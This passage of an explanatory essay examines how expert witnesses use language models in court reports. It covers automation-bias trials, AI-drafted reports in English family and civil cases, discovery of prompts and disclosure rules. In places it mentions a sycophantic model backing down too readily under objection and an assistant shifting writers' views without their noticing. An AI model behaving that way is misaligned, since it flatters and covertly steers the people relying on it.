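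Newer results show that the assistant shifted attitudes more than similar suggestions that participants only read as fixed text, so writing with the suggestions seems to add to the effect of meeting new arguments. Warning some participants about the bias, either before or after the task, didn't reduce the shift. An on-screen notice that AI output may be biased probably won't protect a psychologist much either.

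The participants were members of the public writing about general questions. They had no case file and would not be cross-examined. A psychologist with 400 pages of evidence may be harder to sway, but she also has a reason to go along with a draft that favours the side that hired her. There seem to be no experiments in which experts wrote reports on the same file with models that leaned in different directions, although Murrie and colleagues' design would suit one well.

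### Asking for the other side

An obvious remedy is to ask the model for the opposing case, and older research on human judgement supports this. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. That price influenced the experts much less if they first had to give reasons it might be wrong.

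Those experts thought of the reasons themselves. A psychologist who asks a model for objections only has to read them, so the benefit may be smaller. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, the closest test with a language model, examples chosen to contradict a participant's guess helped, but about twice as many people found the rule when the chatbot chose examples without regard to the guess.

Hearing two equally strong cases can also help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), participants answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right more often after two models argued for different answers than after one model argued for a single answer. Each model could quote from the story, and participants could see which quotations were genuine.

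If an expert has a model write a 20-page report and only then asks for objections, she compares a finished argument with half a page of bullet points, and the report has already influenced her. If she answers the objections, a sycophantic model may also back down too easily. But a model can write a fluent opposing case even when almost all the evidence is on one side, and an expert who gives both cases equal weight could move away from a correct opinion.

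The purpose of the request matters too. KnightHawk told Blaze Media that its engineer had used AI to review "questions, arguments, and counterarguments" in the 3M case, so he may well have read the opposing arguments. But an expert who reads counterarguments to prepare for cross-examination, rather than to find out whether he is wrong, may only make his original opinion easier to defend.

The evidence favours asking the model early, without revealing the preferred answer. Before she drafts anything, the psychologist could open two separate chats, give both the same documents, and ask one for the best case that the accident caused the impairment and the other for the best case that it did not. She would not mention her own view or who hired her in either chat. She would then have two arguments of similar length and could look up the facts on which they differ, such as the date in the doctor's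 letter. This would take perhaps an hour, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes experts' opinions.

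## Do experts notice when the model is wrong?

An expert can correct a slanted draft or add back a missing school report only if she notices the problem. In experiments with planted errors, trained professionals notice many of them but still do clearly worse than colleagues given correct advice.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group tested this with a language model in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers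 put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The middle column combines three flawed cases with three sound ones. If the physicians in that group did as well as the other group on the sound cases, they got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). On that assumption, they missed the diagnosis in nearly three out of ten flawed cases that the other group would have gotten right.

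The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from following bad advice. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and worked alone might still score below a colleague who was given a correct one. The trial also can't be used to tell whether the training helped, because everyone had it. The sample was small and came from one country. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 people enrolled, while the preprint lists 44. Physicians had about 12 minutes for each written case and may have checked less than they would have for a real patient.

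### Giving up a right answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with advice from an AI system. The system was software trained to detect and classify cells in images, not a language model. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

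When the experts had no time limit, the software's advice reduced their average error in estimating the percentage of tumour cells from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But one common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and in 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert changed an estimate from one side of that threshold to the other to agree with the software. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

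Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of about 7%, and cite earlier medical studies that found between 6% and 11%. This is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the software was right, so the rate among experts who started out right and then received wrong advice must be higher. If there were 100 such cases, it would be 38%. Experts who estimate the same image twice will also sometimes give different answers without any advice, so the software may not have caused all 38 changes.

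The experts anchored on the software's figure. After accounting for their own first estimate, their final estimate was about 4.4 points higher for every ten points that the software's figure was higher. Giving a second opinion nearly as much weight as one's own can be reasonable, but the experts moved towards the software's figure both when this improved their estimate and when it made it worse.

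Radiologists reading mammograms did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

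| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the product was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were false.

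Clinicians accept wrong advice outside the laboratory too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary medication.

Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. A psychologist who asks a colleague instead of a model therefore still faces some of the same risk.

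### Do experts do better at their own work?

Much of the research on automation bias tested people who had little reason to care about the answer. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked into why some studies find automation bias and others don't. (Explainable AI systems show reasons or evidence for their advice.) They counted nine that did and four that didn't.

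Five of the studies that found bias used online crowd workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise, but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three had experts do their own kind of task, and found much weaker bias. These counts add up to ten studies rather than nine, so they are slightly off. All four studies that found no bias had experts do their own kind of task. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a large part of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

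This is good news for expert assessment, because a psychologist who signs a court report has a strong incentive to get it right. But the studies in the survey also differ in many other ways, including task difficulty. A study of a few dozen clinicians may also be too small to detect a real effect. And the theory doesn't fit the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists did their usual kind of work and the effect was very large. Perhaps they took more risks because no real patient depended on the answer, or the ten correct suggestions at the start led them to trust the later ones.

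Experts also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

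Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of relevant studies find that people distrust and override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. If so, the typical expert may reject too much advice rather than accept too much. But the two faults don't cancel out. A psychologist who rejects a model's sound suggestion about childhood trauma and later accepts a wrong date from it has made two mistakes.

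### What makes an expert more likely to defer?

People seem to catch fewer errors when correcting them takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants judged whether each figure was correct "according to the AI", although the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Half of the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

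However, the extra work didn't make them less accurate overall. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and scored 68% compared with 66% for the others. Once Beck and colleagues accounted for differences such as age and time spent, accuracy was the same in both groups. Having to supply an answer may discourage careless objections as well as good ones. The participants weren't experts, and typing a number takes seconds. Rewriting an opinion takes a psychologist far longer, so psychologists are probably more tempted to let something pass.

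The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In an assessment, an expert who compares the draft with the file will probably notice that a score of 87 has become 78. But if the draft compares a correct score with the norms for the wrong age group, every number may match the test sheet, and she has to know the test to see the problem.

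In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts given a ten-second countdown gave up correct answers for wrong ones as often as they did without it (7%), but their average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. They also gave the software's figure more weight under time pressure. However, a countdown differs from the pressure of a busy week, and with only 19 such changes in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in frequency.

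Experience helps but doesn't protect fully, as the mammogram readers show. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignores the advice) to 1 (adopts it completely) and found an average of about 0.5. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, lowered reliance by 0.06. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the software slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. An expert's confidence after reading a model's answer is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it.

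An expert's experience may cover only part of her report. A forensic psychologist with 20 years in court may have read very few brain scans, so she is closer to a novice when checking a model's summary of one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often, and that users defer more to output that is harder to verify.

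Overreliance is a greater risk in uncertain cases than in obvious ones. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when a case is uncertain or the data conflict, and may not look at its advice when the answer is plain. Courts rarely need an expert for obvious cases, so the cases an expert sees are disproportionately the kind in which people defer to AI.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who disliked AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so doubting a figure was usually right. If a model were wrong in only one of 50 statements, equally suspicious people could end up mostly flagging correct ones. A bonus for accuracy made no difference, though it was only 75 pence and only the top 10% of participants could win it.

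Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experts tend to defer more to a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Explanations made little difference in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were right in 61.7% of cases without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An explanation from a language model might help more, because it can cite a page that the expert can open, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

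Warnings on particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2025 trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians did better than the control group by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

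The method relies on the other models not making the same mistake. If they all make it, the light will be green, and the expert may check less than she would have without the light. A model's own confidence score is an even weaker guide. Maximin Lange, who tested models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model could give an unfamiliar kind of patient the same confidence score as a textbook case.

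A system can also withhold advice when it is unsure. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that patients had. Perhaps some clinicians took the lack of advice to mean that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission.

### Why better models can be harder to check

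Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and checking one statement takes the psychologist three minutes. She used to find an error every 30 minutes on average, and now she finds one every two and a half hours. After an afternoon of checking that turns up one wrong date, she may reasonably decide to spend the next afternoon on something else.

She also has more reason to doubt herself. Take a yes-or-no question that she would answer correctly 85% of the time, and assume that her mistakes and the model's are independent. If the model is right 90% of the time and the two disagree, the model is right in 61% of the disagreements:

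(0.90 × 0.15) / (0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85) = 0.61

If the model is right 98% of the time, the share of disagreements in which it is right rises to 90%. An expert who then defers to it whenever they disagree will usually be right, but she will also accept every model error she had spotted. She can avoid this by checking the file when they disagree. If they disagree about a date, for example, the doctor's letter can settle it, while her memory and the model's overall accuracy cannot.

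The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Suppose an older model makes equal numbers of digit errors and rule errors. At the catch rates Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch about 57% of them overall. If a newer model no longer gets digits wrong but still misapplies rules, reviewers who are just as careful would catch 31%.

The more accurate model is still preferable. If a model makes 20 errors and the expert catches 16, four reach the report. If a model makes only five, she would have to miss all five for more errors to reach the report. But a court learns less from hearing that "the expert reviewed every line" when the model is good, because her review probably removed a smaller share of the errors.

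It is unclear whether a system's good record makes people less careful. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. But in their own experiment, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Three suggestions may be too few to build trust. A psychologist who has used the same tool for two years has seen thousands of its statements, and no experiment described here lasted nearly that long.

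### Losing the ability to check

An expert who uses a model for years may also lose some of the skill she needs to catch its mistakes. The most direct evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, although its AI was not a language model but a system that marked possible growths on a video image. The doctors' unassisted detection rate fell six percentage points, from 28% to 22%. That is a drop of about a fifth, not the 6% decline that Van Zyl describes.

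A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or in how busy the clinics were. It also doesn't show whether the loss is permanent. If the doctors had got used to waiting for a marker to appear, a few weeks without the AI might bring the skill back.

For writing, van Zyl relies on an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. Those who had used the model wrote worse when the researchers took it away, and had weaker brain connectivity. Van Zyl concludes that using a model causes lasting changes in how people think, but the experiment doesn't establish this. People who put less thought into their earlier essays might well struggle to write alone even without any lasting change. Van Zyl also cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical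 thinking, but people who find critical thinking hard may use AI more.

Trainees could be at greater risk than experienced experts because they may never learn to spot the model's errors. A psychologist who has written 300 reports unaided can recognize a weak argument about causation, but one who has only edited a model's drafts may not. Van Zyl worries that a generation of psychologists could come to depend on the technology. There is little direct evidence for this yet in psychology.

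Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that few people worry about getting slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are extremely reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and the skills people could lose include the judgement they need to notice errors. A psychologist can get slower at formatting tables without harming anyone, but if she gets worse at thinking of alternative explanations, she becomes less able to check the next draft and may not notice the decline.

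### From test cases to signed reports

Most of these experiments asked for one answer that the researchers could mark right or wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that even the randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have mostly used fixed written cases or structured tasks. An expert report contains hundreds of statements, takes days to write and often ends in an opinion that nobody can verify.

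Radiology comes closer, because radiologists produce written reports. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors that researchers had planted in reports. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when a report had one or two planted errors, and 4.2 when it had five to seven. This suggests that even specialists who are looking for errors miss some in the worst reports, though the averages aren't exact detection rates because the radiologists may have logged some problems that weren't planted. They raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

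The researchers meant every error they planted to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant. If specialists can't agree on which errors matter in a radiology report, agreement will probably be harder for a psychological report, where the importance of a sentence depends on what the court is asking.

Experts also miss errors when no AI is involved. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that experienced radiologists who double-check reports miss up to 10% of subtle but clinically important errors. A psychologist who misses one in ten errors in a model's draft may therefore be doing no worse than a good reviewer of a colleague's work.

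Wrong advice probably lowers accuracy in written assessments too, as it did among physicians and radiologists. Nothing about psychologists' training suggests that they are immune. Errors that require expert knowledge to detect should also be hard to catch in written assessments. Anchoring should occur there as well, since the experiments on co-writing also found that a model's text can shift people's views.

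These percentages don't carry over to real assessments. Researchers plant many errors so that they can study them with few participants, and a current model summarising a clean set of records may make far fewer. A psychologist also has days rather than minutes, has information from meeting the claimant that the model lacks, and can return to a doubtful passage the next morning. But she may also be reading a long draft late at night before a filing deadline, under time pressure closer to that of the ten-second countdown.

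Researchers could measure how well experts check the factual parts of a report by planting a wrong date or leaving a school report out of a summary, giving psychologists the draft and the full file, and counting how many notice. To test how well experts catch errors in the opinion itself, researchers would need to know whether the accident caused the memory impairment, and often nobody does. The experiment suggested earlier, with drafts that lean in different directions, could show how a draft influences experts' opinions but not which opinions are right.

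The same uncertainty makes it hard for experts to learn from their mistakes. A radiologist sometimes learns from a biopsy that she missed a cancer. The psychologist in the memory case will hear what the court decided, but the judge may have relied on her report, so a favourable judgment is weak evidence that she was right to accept the model's draft.

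## When does drafting help become authorship, and what must be disclosed?

In Cornwall Council v M and F [2026] EWFC 306, a family court in Truro heard evidence in September 2026 from an expert who had used Microsoft Copilot to turn her notes into a complete report. This appears to be the first English decision to examine an expert witness's use of AI in detail. The fullest account of the case is *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

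The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes a case in which a council wanted care orders for three children. In April, the judge found that the parents had physically abused two of the children and an older sibling over a considerable period. By September the mother had returned to her country of origin. The father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives abroad to raise the children. An independent social worker wrote five assessments of the parents and relatives, including updates. Independent social workers add cost and delay, and courts usually give their conclusions considerable weight.

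Her first report didn't mention AI. In answer to later questions, she said she had used Copilot, in a closed system, to organise information and help with drafting. She said it had not produced evidence, done any analysis or formed conclusions, and that she had reviewed, amended and verified all the content.

Two of the social worker's later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts. According to one comment, the new version was about half as long, avoided advocacy and was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". According to the other, the wording "keeps the tone balanced and analytical". She said in the witness box that Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions were hers.

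### Why the judge gave the report little weight

Judge Flexman had no significant objection to using Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct spelling and grammar. He was more concerned about its use to write the report from notes. The social worker may have supplied the conclusions, but Copilot had produced the analysis, the subheadings, the layout and the way the argument developed. He had also heard her speak, and thought the report's language differed markedly from her own. He concluded from the stray comments that nobody had checked the text adequately.

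The judge described a sliding scale from acceptable to unacceptable use, and accepted that help with presentation can be hard to tell from authorship. He also accepted that the source material was hers and that she hadn't asked Copilot to write a report unaided. Even so, he considered her use of it higher-risk, and it reduced the weight he could give the document.

The judge connected this to an existing rule that an expert report in the family courts must identify who carried out any test, examination or interview, so that the court knows who is accountable for what. He thought that using AI could resemble involving a third party, depending on what the AI did.

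The judge did not trace all the faults in the evidence to Copilot. Some problems in the reports could have come from either the software or the original notes. He also found that the social worker's written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought. Copilot can't be the whole explanation, because she gave her oral evidence herself, although an expert who hasn't written her own analysis may find it harder to explain. Shorter accounts can miss these other faults. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) mentions only the AI use as the reason the evidence was given low weight. The case therefore doesn't show how a court would treat a clear, well-reasoned report that an expert produced in the same way and defended well.

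The judge's view of transcription also deserves some caution. He noted that Copilot was a closed, secure tool with "no risk of publication", which addresses privacy but not accuracy. The Transparency Project mentions research by JUSTICE, a law reform charity, on the transcription tools that council social workers use. These tools tend to fill in gaps, and a social worker who gives evidence months later may find that her own note does not match the meeting she remembers.

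### Three ways of drawing the line

The judge drew on guidance that the Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, published in January 2026. The Academy classes generating substantive content for a report as high risk, and summarising information and checking grammar, spelling and punctuation as low risk. It suggests that experts tell the solicitors who instruct them before any high-risk use, but says they may not need to disclose low-risk use.

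Hudon instead separates clerical work that the expert can check against the documents, which he finds defensible, from reasoning about what they mean.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the report's definitions. AI generates substantive content if it produces or modifies that content, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". AI influences substantive content if it affects how someone selects, analyses, develops or evaluates that content, without producing any of it.

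The table applies the three approaches to four uses. Some of these classifications are a matter of interpretation.

| Use | Academy of Experts | Hudon | Civil Justice Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Low risk | Clerical | Neither, unless a correction changes the meaning |
| Chronology of the file | Probably low risk, as a summary | Clerical, if the expert can check it | Probably influences; generates if it goes into the report |
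| Suggested list of tests | Unclear | Reasoning | Influences |
| Report written from notes | High risk | Clerical and reasoning mixed | Generates |

All three approaches allow grammar correction. But a model that changes "may have contributed" to "contributed" has modified the psychologist's opinion, and under the council's definition it doesn't matter that she only asked for better grammar. She has to compare the two versions to know whether she has anything to declare.

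A chronology is harder to classify. In the memory case, putting the doctor's June letter under the wrong date could reverse the conclusion on causation. Yet the psychologist could reasonably regard the chronology as a low-risk summary and never mention it. Hudon's approach works only if the psychologist reads the file, because otherwise she can't check the chronology for omissions. Under the council's definition, a chronology has influenced her report if it affects which events she considers. Lewis Silkin worries that, for ordinary witnesses, the definition could cover sensible uses such as putting raw evidence in date order.

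The three approaches differ most on the list of tests. In the invented case of the nine-year-old girl, the psychologist never asked about trauma because the model hadn't suggested it, yet the report need not contain any of the model's words. The uses listed by the Academy include "self-education", such as asking for an explanation of a technical concept, and the psychologist could honestly describe her question that way. Hudon would presumably call it reasoning, since no document in the file shows what an interview about trauma would have revealed. Only the council's definition clearly makes the list something to declare, which is a good reason to prefer that definition.

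When a model drafts a report from notes, its contribution depends largely on how much of the reasoning the notes already contain. If the psychologist has written 12 pages explaining each inference, a model that turns them into tidy paragraphs mostly helps with presentation. If she has half a page of bullet points, such as "partner says April, employer says autumn", and the draft explains why the employer is the more reliable witness, the model has supplied part of the argument. Unlike a single "high risk" label, the judge's sliding scale can account for this difference.

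Authorship therefore seems to depend on who did the reasoning. The proportion of words that came from the model, which lawyers argued over in the 3M case, is a poor measure of that. A model asked to correct punctuation may retype every word of a report without affecting the opinion. If a model suggests a test that the expert then runs, the suggestion may decide the outcome even though none of the report's wording came from the model.

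The council's term "influence" also has a weakness, because people often can't tell what has influenced them. In the co-writing experiments, most participants didn't notice that the assistant had shifted their views. An expert who asks herself whether a model influenced her may sincerely answer no and be wrong. The council also recommends that the court rules identify activities capable of influencing content, which would largely solve this problem. A psychologist knows whether she asked a model for a list of tests, even if she can't tell whether the list changed her choice.

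### What experts have to declare

England and Wales do not yet have a rule specifically requiring experts to declare AI use in civil cases. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) summarises the council's 15 recommendations, one of which would require an expert to declare if AI generated or influenced the substantive content of her report. She would have to give enough information for the court and the other side to assess her method and whether AI was appropriate for it. She would have to name the tool only if they needed to know it.

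Ordinary witnesses would face a stricter requirement. They would have to declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. The council compares such use of AI to coaching a witness. The difference makes sense because a witness to a car crash should report what she remembers in her own words, while an expert gives an opinion based on methods that others can examine. An expert may therefore use a model as part of her method if she explains how.

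The committee that writes the civil court rules still has to consider the recommendations, and the council will look at progress in its next annual review. Even if the committee adopts them, they will cover only civil proceedings, not family cases such as Cornwall, which have their own rules.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wants experts to start disclosing their use of AI now. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* lists her as deputy chair of its working group. According to So, she told a conference of expert witnesses in November 2026 that they could face searching questions in cross-examination if they failed to disclose AI use that affected their evidence. She advised them to discuss any intended use with their solicitors first, even if their instructions don't mention AI.

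Disclosing the name of the software may not be enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes another 2026 case, Abbott v MOD, in which the court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results. Language models raise a similar problem because their prompts and answers don't show why they produced one sentence rather than another. But a psychologist can often avoid this problem by citing evidence that doesn't depend on the model. For example, if a draft from the model dates the start of a client's forgetfulness to before Christmas, she can cite the doctor's letter that supports this.

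The Federal Court of Canada's notice on AI, updated in May 2024, requires a declaration in the first paragraph of a document that contains AI-generated content. The notice covers documents prepared for litigation and filed with the court, which seem to include most expert reports. It requires no declaration if AI only suggested changes, made recommendations or criticised a person's text, and that person then considered the changes and made them by hand.

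In Canada, a report that Copilot wrote from notes would therefore need a declaration, and a chronology pasted into a report probably would too. The list of tests a model suggested for the nine-year-old girl probably wouldn't, because it adds no text to the report. Readers would learn that a model had turned the notes into paragraphs, but not that a model had helped decide which evidence to collect.

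Practice Note SC Gen 23 of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which took effect in February 2025, prohibits experts from using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report's content without the court's prior permission. An expert seeking permission must identify the program, what she wants to use it for and the expected benefit. If the court agrees, she must show in the report which parts she prepared with AI, keep a record of how she used it, such as her prompts, and normally attach that record. The practice note doesn't apply to software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes or formats.

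Under this practice note, the social worker in Cornwall would have needed permission before using Copilot to write anything, which would probably have prevented the surprise in the witness box. But an expert may not know at the start of a case whether she will want help with a 10,000-page file, and a court has to spend time on each request. It is unclear whether "prepare" covers a list of tests that never appears in the report. If it doesn't, the New South Wales rule is the strictest of these on drafting but leaves the same gap as Canada's.

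### Can the other side demand the prompts?

An expert chooses what to write in a declaration. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can also demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, the two sides disagree about whether discovery covers an expert's prompts.

The foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell and other companies in Connecticut under federal clean water and waste laws. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had to narrow the companies' documents to a manageable set. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, the foundation's lawyers described her tool as a licensed program that uses ChatGPT. Shell asked for the prompts.

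On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell. He considered an expert's methodology "fair ground for discovery" and held that Oreskes's methodology included how she had narrowed down the documents. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first federal decision of its kind.

The foundation also argued that an agreement between the parties about expert discovery protected the prompts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), this failed because the agreement didn't mention AI. The foundation further argued that it had nothing more to hand over because Oreskes had used "search terms", not "prompts". Dechert, another law firm, reports that the judge rejected this because Oreskes's research assistant had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration.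 He ordered the foundation either to disclose any prompts or queries or to swear that none exist.

The order has had no practical effect so far. The foundation objected and asked for a delay. eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026) reports that Shell opposed the delay, arguing that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules". On 3 June the district court suspended the order while it considers the objection, and in early December it was still suspended, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck. To overturn the order, the foundation must show that it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law. ACEDS, an organisation for specialists in electronic discovery, points out that the magistrate judge wrote only a short docket entry and no separate opinion. Other courts therefore have little reasoning to follow even if the order survives.

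Shell has the better argument about document selection. Suppose one expert asks a model for "documents that discuss the danger" and another asks for "documents showing that the company knew about the danger". The second expert may never see a memo in which an engineer honestly concluded that the site was safe. Every quotation in her report could still be accurate, and only the prompt would reveal why her selection was one-sided. A list of keywords can exclude the same memo, so it shouldn't matter much whether Oreskes used "prompts" or "search terms".

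There is also a case for limiting disclosure. An expert may try 40 queries to learn what a tool can do, and a lawyer could read the worst one aloud to a jury. Experts also need some room to think, which is one reason the federal rules generally protect drafts of their reports from discovery. Courts have not settled how far that protection covers a conversation in which a model writes the draft. If they protect such conversations but not searches, the other side could learn how an expert chose her documents without learning whether a model wrote her analysis.

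### The em dash in Taction v. Apple

If an expert provides neither a declaration about AI use nor the prompts, lawyers may try to infer AI use from the text. In a patent dispute with Taction Technology, Apple argued that an expert's "increased use of the em dash in her corrected report" showed that she had used AI. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, the court found this evidence "unimpressive" and "unpersuasive".

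The court was right, because people also use em dashes, and an editor or a word processor can add them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an expert used a model to revise her report. Suppose also that em dashes become more frequent in 60% of reports revised with a model and in 30% of those revised without one. Noticing more em dashes then raises the probability that she used a model from 30% to 46%, so she still probably didn't. Even if she did, she may have used it only to correct punctuation.

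The comments in the Cornwall reports were far stronger evidence, because hardly any social worker would write in her own report that the new version avoided advocacy. The judge also compared the social worker's speech with her prose. That would have been weak evidence alone, since many people write more formally than they speak, but by then the social worker had already told the court what Copilot did.

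Model-written text may become easier to detect. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, Google says it already watermarks text from its Gemini app, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would do the same. Software can use a watermark to estimate how likely it is that a particular model produced a text. A watermark could show whether a model wrote the sentences, but not whether the expert had worked out the argument before she asked for them. It also would not reveal a list of tests that the psychologist read but never copied.

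### Is disclosure worth the trouble?

Disclosure rules could stop experts from using helpful tools. Lewis Silkin raises this concern about the council's broad definition for ordinary witnesses, and it seems to apply to experts too. Suppose a model's chronology saves the psychologist a working day, but she expects to spend half a day explaining it under cross-examination. Many experts would do without it, and if the file is too long to read in full, they might find fewer of the pages that matter.

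Access to prompts could discourage good practice. A psychologist might ask a model for each side's arguments in separate chats to avoid a one-sided opinion, but the side she disappoints could quote only the prompt that asked for arguments against it and make her look biased. She can protect herself by disclosing both prompts together and explaining their purpose. A court that allows access to prompts should let her do this, and should not treat a request for one side's arguments as proof of bias.

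Declarations could also become a formality. If most experts use a model for something, most reports may end with the same sentence, saying that AI assisted with drafting and the expert reviewed all the content. Careless experts can copy that sentence too, so it doesn't help a court tell them from careful ones. The social worker in Cornwall had given much the same assurance, and two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments.

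A specific declaration is more useful. In the memory case, the psychologist might write: "A language model put the records in date order. I compared each entry with its source and read the medical and school records in full. The model also suggested six tests, and I gave four of them." The insurer's lawyer can then ask why she left out the other two. She could still lie or exaggerate, but a false statement about reading the school records is easier to expose than a vague claim to have reviewed everything.

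The objection about trust is harder to answer, because some readers will think less of a sound report once they know that a model helped with it. Most respondents to the National Register's survey did not agree that using AI to write reports was ethical, so an opposing expert may well treat a declaration of AI use as an admission of wrongdoing. If judges do the same, disclosure will leave an honest expert less credible than one who says nothing.

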